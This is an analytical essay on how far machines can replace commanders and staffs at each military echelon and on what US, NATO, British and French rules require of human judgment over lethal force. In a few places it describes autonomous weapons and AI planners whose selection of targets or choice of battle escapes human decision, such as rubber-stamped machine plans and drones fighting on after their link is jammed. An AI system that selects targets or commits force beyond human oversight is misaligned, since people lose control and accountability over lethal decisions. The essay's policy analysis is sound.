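# Which Level of Military Command Must Keep Human Judgment When Machines Fill the Levels Below

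## Command levels, staffs and the ways machines can take their place

An army divides authority among levels of command, or echelons. A sergeant leads a squad of about ten soldiers, a colonel commands a brigade of about four thousand, and a general may command several hundred thousand people across a whole theatre of war. From the middle levels up, each commander has a staff of officers who gather information, write plans and coordinate units on the commander's behalf. Armed forces are now giving machines some of the work of both soldiers and staffs. Drones find and attack targets at the lowest levels, and software drafts plans in higher headquarters. Soldiers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how far this can go before human control over the use of force becomes a formality.

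### The echelons

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives the sizes and ranks of the American ladder, which allied armies broadly share.

| Echelon | Typical size | Leader or commander | How far ahead it looks | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squad | 4–12 | Sergeant | Minutes | Where to take cover, when to fire |
| Platoon | 16–50 | Lieutenant | Minutes to hours | How squads move and cover one another |
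| Company | 60–200 | Captain | The next few hours | How to carry out one task, such as holding a bridge |
| Battalion | 400–1,000 | Lieutenant colonel | Hours to a day or so | Where each company goes |
| Brigade | 4,000–4,700 | Colonel | Hours to days | Where to fight, and with what mix of forces |
| Division | 12,000–16,000 | Major general | Up to about five days | Which brigade gets priority, what to strike far behind the enemy's front |
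| Corps | 40,000–100,000 | Lieutenant general | The length of a battle | How divisions and their supplies fit together |
| Theatre army | 100,000–300,000 | General | A whole campaign | Which forces a campaign needs, and for what objective |

The U.S. Army's *Corps and Division Operations*, a public guide to its units, gives rough sizes of 1,500 to 3,200 soldiers for a brigade and 20,000 to 40,000 for a corps. The brigade matters most for what follows because the standard American type has its own infantry or armour, artillery, engineers, reconnaissance and supply, so it can fight a small battle largely by itself.

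Levels of command differ as much in how long their fights last as in their size. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-94* (2021), the manual for its larger headquarters, brigades and the units below them fight clashes that last minutes, hours or days, while divisions and corps fight the longer battles made up of these clashes. The manual also warns against judging a headquarters' political importance by its place in the hierarchy. A headquarters works at the tactical, operational or strategic level depending on its role at the time, and a corps that normally fights battles can run a whole joint operation.

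### What a staff does

A staff turns a task from the headquarters above into orders for the units below. The American version of this work is called the military decision-making process. Officers receive and analyse the mission, then develop several courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out who goes where, when, and with what support. They wargame each plan against the enemy's likely responses. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the order.

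A division's staff plans continuously. *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning* (Campbell and Fujinaka, 2025) describes one cell that plans 120 to 72 hours ahead, a second that plans 72 to 24 hours ahead, and a third that runs the current fight. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) illustrates the arrangement with the American 9th Infantry Division in Normandy in June 1944. The division passed through another division's lines on the 14th, seized bridgeheads over the Douve River on the 16th, reached the coast by the 18th and turned ninety degrees to attack Cherbourg on the 19th. Under today's arrangement, one cell would have run the passage through the lines while another finished the orders for the river crossing and the remaining cell planned the attacks beyond it. Much of a staff's influence over who is attacked therefore comes days before the attack.

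Planning is slow and easily goes wrong. Harrell puts a full planning cycle at about two days. Some division staffs have more than 580 posts, but only nine are in the long-range planning cell and five in the mid-range cell. He reports that divisions in exercises often combine the wargame with drafting plans, or skip it.

A company has no such staff. In *Planning in a Time Constrained Environment* (2025), Perez, a major at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, works through the case of an imaginary captain whose company must move in three hours. Army custom gives a leader a third of the available time and leaves the rest to subordinates, so the captain has one hour. He spends five minutes taking in the order and warning his platoons, twenty-five sketching a plan, twenty completing it and ten issuing it. His lieutenants work out what the enemy might do, and his second-in-command counts supplies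 and vehicles, but the captain devises the course of action himself. The commander is also the planner at this level, so software that drafts the company's plan takes over part of the commander's job.

### Commander's intent

Western armies coordinate these levels through mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. The U.S. Army's command doctrine, *ADP 6-0* (2019), justifies this practice on the grounds that nobody in a battle knows enough to make every important decision or could keep up with them all. The idea owes much to Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, who thought that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to contain only the essentials.

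When a plan no longer suits the situation, subordinates rely on the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. Commanders write it themselves, ideally in no more than a brief paragraph. The British field marshal William Slim recalled that he never wrote a whole operation order during the war, but he did draft the intention, which he thought was the most important part.

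In American doctrine, each commander's intent must fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember and understand it. A captain should therefore know what both the battalion commander and the brigade's colonel want. A commander can check that a subordinate has understood the intent by asking for the subordinate's plan. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman what he wanted done to the Confederate army facing Sherman, left the method to him, and asked for his plan, which showed Grant that Sherman had understood.

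Under this system, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what subordinates do with it, and they keep some decisions to themselves. They tighten control when many units must act in close sequence, as in a river crossing, and loosen it in a pursuit. How much they delegate also depends on risk, trust and legal or ethical ambiguity. The level at which a person decides therefore already varies from one operation to the next, even without machines.

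### Assisting, planning and commanding

A machine can serve at an echelon by helping the people who plan there. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, imagine terrain analysis for platoon leaders, software that refines options for a brigade's staff, and supply forecasts for a whole theatre. Some tools of this kind are in service, and Matei and Reed report that the American Maven Smart System cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from twelve hours to under a minute. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry company in 2028 in which algorithms propose places to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders correct the proposals and give the orders.

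Machines take on a larger role when they replace the staff under a human commander. A machine planner, software that produces courses of action or orders, then does the drafting, and the commander chooses. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen argues that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own tools and subtasks, could draft plans and generate courses of action for a much smaller headquarters. A smaller headquarters is attractive partly because large command posts are easy for an enemy to find and shell. Jensen's team tested designs for such a staff against three scenarios of great-power conflict, and favoured one in which agents revise plans continuously and offer the commander options to consider and refine.

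Replacing the commander is a larger step, because the machine then receives an intent from above and decides how to fulfil it. Jensen and Kwon reason that a soldier could give an autonomous swarm an objective, a purpose and some limits, and the swarm would work out the rest. This would require the algorithm and the soldier to share a set of reference points. Human officers acquire such reference points through years of common training, and whether data can supply an equivalent is an open question.

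A machine that replaces a commander's staff can, in practice, replace the commander too. A colonel who signs every plan the machine offers remains the commander only formally. Matei and Reed cite a warning from Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence, could leave AI systems in effective command of human teams.

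### Weapons that select and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system differs from a machine planner. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, cites the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once activated, including weapons that a supervisor can override. A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends but does not release a weapon, so it falls outside the definition however much it influences the choice of target.

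Matei and Reed open with a scene from Ukraine that shows how much software can influence a strike that a person requests. An intelligence captain near Bakhmut looks at a display from which software has filtered out most of what the drones recorded. An alert marks a suspected armoured column that has stopped three kilometres away, and the software suggests the spot may be an artillery staging point. The captain requests a strike, which lands moments later. No autonomous weapon took part and a person made the request, but the software had determined what he took the target to be.

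Planning can be automated without automating weapons, and vice versa. A brigade could use machine-written plans while human crews fire every weapon, or a fully human chain of command could send out drones that pick their own targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons.

### Whose loop?

People usually describe human control with the metaphor of a loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) takes the standard definitions from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input.

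Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on what counts as the loop. A British training card, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, produced in collaboration with the defence laboratory Dstl, gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates the interception. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the launch, but out of it if the loop is the guidance. DiNapoli finds the same ambiguity in plans for unmanned aircraft that accompany a crewed fighter, whose pilot would be "calling plays" for them, in the words of a former Air Force secretary. Some would put that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of it.

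Describing a commander as in, on or out of the loop is harder when there are several echelons. Suppose a colonel tells a machine-run company to hold a bridge and then watches its progress on a screen. The colonel is in the loop for the decision to hold the bridge, on the loop for the company's orders, and out of the loop for any strike too quick to stop. All three descriptions are true, so an official could quote whichever sounds best.

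DiNapoli adds that the phrases set no standard for what the person must do. Someone who understands the situation and someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on are equally "in the loop". Agents that choose their own subtasks make the person's role even less clear, and Annett's *Losing the Loop* treats it as an open question how far humans can stay involved as systems become more autonomous. Armed forces have responded with finer scales of autonomy, but a scale also needs to specify clearly which decision it measures.

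### A brigade at a river

In an invented case used here to compare the levels, a division orders one of its brigades to stop an enemy armoured column. The column must cross a river, either by a bridge in the north or by a ford in the south that lies one kilometre from the border of a neutral country. The colonel commanding the brigade will act through a battalion, a company and a drone team. The colonel's intent is to keep the column on the far bank until the following night without any fire landing across the border.

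| Echelon | Decision | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Whether to fight at the river at all | The division's purpose, and the risk of drawing in the neutral state |
| Battalion | Which crossing to defend in strength | Terrain, and the enemy's likely route |
| Company | Which vehicles to attack first | Which losses would halt the column, such as its bridging equipment |
| Drone team | Which strike to make, and when | Whether this vehicle is what it seems, and who is near it |

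Every level makes part of the decision to stop, so that decision has no separate row in the table. The drone team can call off one strike, the captain can spare vehicles that have turned back, and the colonel can end the fight.

Under the two-level rule, the colonel's intent should reach the captain. The drone team is one level further down, so the limit about the border reaches the team only if the battalion commander or the captain repeats it. People in the middle of a chain of command routinely pass on such limits, and they also add what the colonel left out.

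Machines could replace human commanders from the bottom up. If the drones choose their own strikes, the captain's choice of vehicles is the last human decision before an engagement (a single use of a weapon against a target or group of targets). If a machine also commands the company, the last human decision is the battalion's choice of crossing. If a machine commands the battalion too, no human below the colonel decides anything, and the colonel's two clauses of intent must cover whatever happens next. The column might turn south to the ford, where civilians from the neutral side are fishing, or half of it might try to surrender, and the colonel foresaw neither possibility.

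If machines fill every level of command up to a certain one, which human decision above them still governs the use of force? A decision governs the use of force only if it shapes what the machines below attack and when they stop. It must also be an act of human judgment, which requires a person with the time, information and authority to decide otherwise.

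## What United States rules require, and of whom

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the armed services and every other part of the department. The department first issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

### Commanders and operators

The directive's central rule requires the services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that "commanders and operators" can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Levels" here means amounts of judgment, not levels of command. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or a weapon, but it does not define a commander, so the term covers both a lieutenant with a platoon and a general with a theatre.

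In the river case, the colonel, the battalion commander and the captain are all commanders. If a machine takes over the captain's post, the company no longer has a commander who could exercise judgment, and the rule doesn't require the army to put one back. The colonel is still a commander, and someone presumably still counts as the drones' operator. Whether they exercise enough judgment together depends entirely on what "appropriate" means.

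A design rule also does not ensure that anyone uses the judgment the design allows. A separate paragraph requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force). These roles depend on function, not rank. A general might authorise the drones, a colonel direct their use and a sergeant operate them, or one captain might do all three.

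Combatant commanders, the four-star officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, have duties of their own. They must use each weapon as officials approved and get new approval before any use that requires senior review. These duties concern kinds of use and do not require a combatant commander to judge any particular attack.

The engineering requirements also call for a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The colonel's ban on fire across the border could therefore become a boundary in the drones' software. The colonel's other wishes are harder to program, such as what a drone should do when half the column tries to surrender.

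### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense classifies these weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Class | What the weapon does by itself | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Finds and tracks possible targets, times the shot, homes in | Selects each target or specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and attacks targets | Watches, and can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage |
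| Autonomous without such supervision | Selects and attacks targets | Activates the weapon |

A semi-autonomous weapon can point out possible targets to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and steer itself to impact. The operator still chooses the individual target or "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a specific target group. A captain uses the drones as semi-autonomous weapons when picking out four bridging vehicles on a screen, and as autonomous weapons when telling them to destroy any bridging vehicle they find.

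It can become unclear during a single attack which of these cases applies. In a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation seen from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, it is uncertain whether it is still attacking the group that a person selected, and whether the commander who approved the attack would answer for unlawful strikes. The problem is likely to be worse for higher commanders, because their choice of target will usually be older by the time a weapon acts on it.

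The same hardware can also move between classes. Tan describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, although operators reportedly decide on each attack. Under the directive, a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous. But the classification depends on how the department intends the weapon to function, so a new setting or order could change a drone's class. Outsiders have trouble telling which class a drone belongs to. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this.

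### Who signs

Except for four exempt uses, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, or putting it into operational use. Two of the three are the same both times: the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers supports these officials.

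Before development, the officials check that the design would allow appropriate human judgment, that the weapon can keep to limits of time and place, and that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the services must have demonstrated that the weapon, its controls and the crew's training allow that judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review.

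These officials judge a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone uses it. They cannot know about the ford, the neutral border or the people fishing there. Their approval can help ensure that a colonel can decide about such things, but they cannot make that decision in advance.

The exempt uses are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attack, provided they target equipment and not people;
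- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive exemptions are easy to justify, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Exempt weapons must still meet the rule on human judgment and go through testing, legal review and ordinary procurement. The department's procurement guidance must also require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the broadest, because it covers offensive and lethal use as long as an operator selects the targets.

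In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who sign can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no test of urgency and no time limit for a waiver. The waiver does not cover the rule on human judgment, so a weapon rushed into service would still have to allow for human judgment, but senior officials would not first check that it does.

The directive would allow an offensive, fully autonomous weapon if the officials approved it. Tan thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the American military does not currently authorise any such weapon, and he knows of no report to the contrary.

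### A machine planner under the directive

The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance. Some of these exclusions matter little for command, since a person aims an unguided shell and no machine selects its target. Others, such as the exclusion of unarmed platforms, matter more because a reconnaissance drone's report that a column is hostile can shape the strike that follows.

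The last exclusion covers any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system, including most of the software that could replace a staff. The department's dictionary, to which the directive refers, defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services, people and means of delivery they need to be self-sufficient. A program that puts a plan on a colonel's screen hardly fits that definition, but one that sends targets straight to a swarm of drones might, because it could count as part of the swarm's equipment.

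The directive gives no example of a machine planner, so we have to infer from its definitions how it applies to one. In the river case, the definitions seem to have the following results.

| What the planner produces | Who or what carries it out | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Courses of action for the colonel | Human commanders and crews | The planner falls outside it |
| A list of vehicles to attack | Drones, after a captain approves each vehicle | The planner falls outside it, and the drones count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review |
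| A list of vehicles to attack | Drones, with no approval in between | The planner and the drones together select and attack targets, so they need senior review |
| An order to hold the ford until night | Drones that choose their own targets | The drones need senior review, and the planner's position is unclear |

The drones remain semi-autonomous when a captain approves a machine's list of targets, because the directive allows software to suggest targets as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select them. The directive sets no minimum time or amount of information for that decision, so the drones would be in the same class whether the captain studied each vehicle or approved forty in a minute.

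If the list goes straight to the drones, they lose their exemption, because an operator must be a person and software therefore cannot be the operator who selects the targets. This works only if officials treat the planner and the drones as one system. Suppose the army buys the drones as semi-autonomous weapons and later connects them to a planner bought under another contract. A machine now selects the targets, although neither product has changed. The directive requires a review when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous. That rule should apply to the connection, but someone still has to recognise the new data link as a modification of a weapon.

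The gap is widest when the planner issues a task and the drones carry it out. An order to defend the ford commits the army to fighting close to the neutral border, and the planner makes that decision. Senior officials would have reviewed the drones, and their review covers the planning process in which the services expect to use the weapon, so they could ask who writes the orders. But if the army replaces the human staff after the review, the drones' algorithms, missions and targets may all stay the same, and nothing clearly requires a second review. A machine could then take over the most consequential decision in the river case without any of the reviewing officials having considered that change.

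Tan also finds it unclear where AI planning agents fall under the directive. He cites the company Scale AI's description of "agentic warfare," in which AI agents offer courses of action to commanders at every echelon and also carry out plans themselves. The question is practical because the Pentagon is developing AI agents for planning and battle management in a project called Agent Network.

Some rules do apply to planning software. The law of war applies to an attack whoever or whatever planned it. The department's 2020 AI principles require its personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care in using AI and to remain responsible for it. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses and creates a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI. Assessing a model can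 show how often its plans are bad, but someone must still decide who has to approve the orders it writes.

### How much judgment is appropriate

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that select targets without meaningful human control, has long objected that the directive does not define "appropriate". Without a definition, critics cannot show that a weapon fails the standard or check an official's statement that it passes. American officials reply that the vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

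A standard for human judgment can vary by weapon and still have stated criteria. The officials have a point that a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea should not need the same amount of human attention as a drone that looks for vehicles in a town. A fixed rule would probably be too strict for the gun or too lax for the drone. Tan lists several relevant criteria, including the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways it might fail. The department could publish such a list and say which combinations call for a person to decide on each target.

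The standard is open enough to support different choices of echelon equally well. Officials could decide that a colonel's judgment is enough for drones over an empty riverbank, but that drones near a village need an operator who approves every strike. They could also decide that a colonel's judgment is enough in both places.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The update is meant to ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also directs agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces an earlier national security memorandum on the subject.

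Its definition of the chain of command is a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. If the revised directive adopts this definition, a machine could not be a link in the chain, and software that ran a company would be a tool of the person above it. That would help to settle who is accountable, but not how many people the chain must contain, because a chain without its captain and battalion commander is still a succession of individuals.

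The memorandum makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but the phrase comes from a paragraph on free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties that does not deal with attacks. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, examines a policy that places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Another provision, which covers AI used for planning as well as weapons, requires agencies to assure that people can monitor and correct all the AI they adopt. A commander could meet this requirement by watching a machine-run company and correcting it when needed, without approving its orders first.

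The order also revived an argument about definitions. These had already become a public issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over several matters, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Tan argues for an update rather than a complete rewrite. He wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and to state where AI planners belong. He also notes that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

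Tan's own prediction suggests that modest changes may not be enough. He expects individual weapons to become parts of a network of machines, with much of the autonomy outside any single weapon, but the directive's reviews and exemptions are all built around the weapon system. A sharper definition of a target group would help with the scattered tanks but do little about a planner that chose the battle.

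The 90 days ran out in September 2026. News reports up to early December give no sign that the department has issued the revision, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress has considered writing rules of this kind into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, within a set of legal requirements. Most of the language came from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

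The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but changed what the department must do about it. Under the directive, weapons have to make judgment possible. Under the committee's text, the department would also have to ensure that personnel actually exercise it. The draft then lists what a system needs:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or end its operation;
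- fail-safes that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The supervision requirement could be demanding. Under the directive, officials can approve an autonomous weapon even if no operator can stop an attack in progress, since that ability defines only the operator-supervised class. Some drones are built to keep fighting after the enemy has jammed their radio link, and it is hard to see how anyone could supervise them at that point. Whether they could meet the requirement would depend largely on whether setting limits before launch counts as supervision.

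Records of the logic behind target selection would help investigators trace a strike back through the software that proposed it, perhaps including a planner. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show over time where human checks had worked. It would give the existing senior reviews the force of law. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The draft prohibits AI outright only in the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

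The draft would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, who is associated with the phrase, aimed to keep authority over lethal force with humans. Responsibility is a weaker demand than judgment because commanders stay responsible for whatever they delegate, so a colonel could be ultimately responsible for a strike without having considered it. Like the directive, the draft refers to commanders and operators without naming an echelon.

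By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a version that the two chambers have negotiated. Its titles on procurement and research include sections on autonomy in uncrewed ships and on drone-based reconnaissance units, but no section heading in them mentions human judgment. General rules on the use of AI could equally well be in a later title, so it is unclear whether the committee's framework survived.

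### Who will command autonomous units

The Pentagon is setting up a headquarters for autonomous forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and said that a four-star officer would lead it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin working by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

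A new combatant command needs legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its bill permits a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, although Liang reads the bill as requiring one. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the authority he already has.

The approved mission is mostly about building and sustaining uncrewed forces. Hegseth promised to move decisions about what to buy and how to adapt it closer to frontline units. Neither the announcement nor the memo, as Vincent reports them, specifies who will decide on attacks, or whether the command's units will fight under its own general or under a regional commander.

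The plans are more specific about careers. Hegseth announced new military specialties for autonomous warfare, and the memo set 4 December as the date for directing the services on career fields in robotics. People with these specialties could lead units of machines, or maintain and supervise machines that a planner commands. The services will have to decide which of these jobs to train them for, and at what rank.

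## NATO and allied frameworks and their scales of autonomy

America's main allies have their own policies on military AI, but none of those examined here specifies the echelon at which a person must decide. The policies differ on when a person must exercise judgment, whether planning software is covered, and how binding the rules are. These differences matter because NATO members often fight under a shared headquarters, where one order can pass through units from several countries.

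### NATO's principles

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, the allies agreed on six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. According to NATO (2022), they committed to keeping any AI they develop or consider deploying in line with these principles.

Under NATO's principle of responsibility and accountability, allies are to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles contain nearly the same phrase but apply it to the department's personnel, while NATO's version does not specify who must exercise that judgment. NATO's principle of governability adds that people must be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the river case, the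 principle would be satisfied if a technician in the drone team, the colonel, or a corps commander far to the rear could do this.

The principles apply to AI in general, so they cover machine planners as well as weapons. This already matters in practice because NATO's operational command bought a version of the Maven system in 2025.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 to respond to generative AI and speed up AI adoption. The priorities listed in NATO (2024) include putting the principles into practice and making the allies' AI systems work together. The revision added no rule about levels of command.

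In the public summary of a separate 2022 plan for autonomous systems, NATO says it wants allies to be able to deploy "systems of systems" together and to "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". "Levels" here means degrees of machine independence, as in the scales described below, not echelons of command. The plan applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI, and lists a shared characterisation of autonomous systems among the things allies still had to develop.

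Under NATO's published definition, which British policy quotes, a system is autonomous to the extent that it can respond to uncertain situations by composing courses of action and choosing among them to reach a goal. The definition is close to a description of staff work, so it fits a machine planner at least as well as a drone.

All of these texts are political commitments, and each government decides how to carry them out. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board gives the allies a forum, helps them apply the principles, and has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI. Which echelon must keep human judgment also remains an open question within the alliance. In *Human Oversight in AI-driven defence* (2025), analysts at C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, ask "at what positions" in AI-driven defence people need to intervene.

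### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

British policy, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry allows people to provide this either by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting the limits of its operation beforehand. To justify the second option, it gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, a case much like those covered by the American exemptions for defensive weapons.

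A commander at almost any level can set limits beforehand. A captain can draw a box on a map for the drones an hour before they fly, and a colonel can do it the previous evening. Both would count as human involvement under the UK policy, which gives no test for when the box is too large or too old. The British campaign group Article 36 objected in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* that the phrase "could mean almost anything". Richard Moyes, one of the group's directors, sat on the ministry's AI ethics panel, but the ministry did not involve the panel in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

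The ministry also states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. How much this rules out depends on how "autonomous" is defined. Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told Parliament that Britain had defined an autonomous system more strictly than others do, as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". Few if any weapons can do that, so the promise ruled out little. The ministry has since adopted a looser description, under which an autonomous system need only act on high-level goals that people set. It can also buy armed drones that it calls autonomous without breaking its promise, as long as it judges the human involvement appropriate. *The Defence Investment Plan*, which the ministry published in June 2026, provides for up to 24 such drones by 2030, to operate alongside Apache helicopters.

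The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, gives much more detail. It applies to all the ministry's staff and separates what they "must" do from what they "should" do. Of the texts compared here, it comes closest to dealing with machines at several echelons, for four reasons.

- **It covers planning software by name.** Its examples of AI within its scope include tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks among crewed and uncrewed units, and plan logistics.
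- **Each project must state where people are involved.** For every agreed context of use, the project has to set out where human involvement takes place and who is ultimately accountable. If the context changes, it has to look at the arrangement again.
- **Projects must divide the work explicitly.** They have to analyse which functions belong to people and which to AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy, and make sure that no gap in accountability opens.
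- **Connected systems need their own analysis.** Projects must consider how a failure in one system could cascade into others.

If a British brigade replaced its human staff with planning software, the second requirement would seem to call for a new statement even if the drones stayed the same. Directive 3000.09 contains no clear equivalent for planning software. JSP 936 also requires documents to disclose that AI helped to produce them, so a captain who receives an order written by a machine should know it. Where AI replaces human decision-making, the project has to consider whether the people's performance targets are still acceptable, which would at least prompt a comparison between the software and the officers it replaced.

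But the directive lets each project decide which level of command must keep human judgment. One project could have the captain approve every strike, another could have the colonel set limits the night before, and both would comply if they had assessed the risks. The most serious ethical risks go to the ministry's second-highest civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers, who judge a system in advance, as the American senior reviewers do. Projects can also tailor requirements they cannot meet. In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist.

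The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years. The investment plan gives a new Uncrewed Systems Centre the lead on regulating autonomy, so it may issue more specific British rules.

### The French ethics committee and the role of command

France gives command a more prominent place. In an April 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, said France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but could develop and use partially autonomous ones under certain conditions.

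The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, including those for attacking targets, beyond the framework people have set. Such a weapon can also decide on actions without military command assessing the situation. The committee objects that it would break the chain of command. It also raises objections based on the law of war, military ethics and the constitutional principle that the state must be free to direct its own armed forces.

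A partially autonomous weapon may still identify, classify and attack targets, but command must first assess the situation. Command then takes responsibility for assigning these tasks to the weapon, within limits of time and space that the weapon cannot change.

This explains what the human contributes more clearly than the British phrase does. Someone in command must have assessed the situation, and a person who merely switches on a drone has not done so. The opinion also leaves changes to the rules to command. If half the enemy column turns south to the ford, drones ordered to fight at the bridge are not allowed to extend their own area to follow it.

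The committee did not specify a rank for "command", so the word is as open as "commanders" in the American directive. It is also unclear how recent the assessment must be. The colonel who studied the river at dusk has in some sense assessed the situation, but may not know about the people who came to fish at the ford at dawn.

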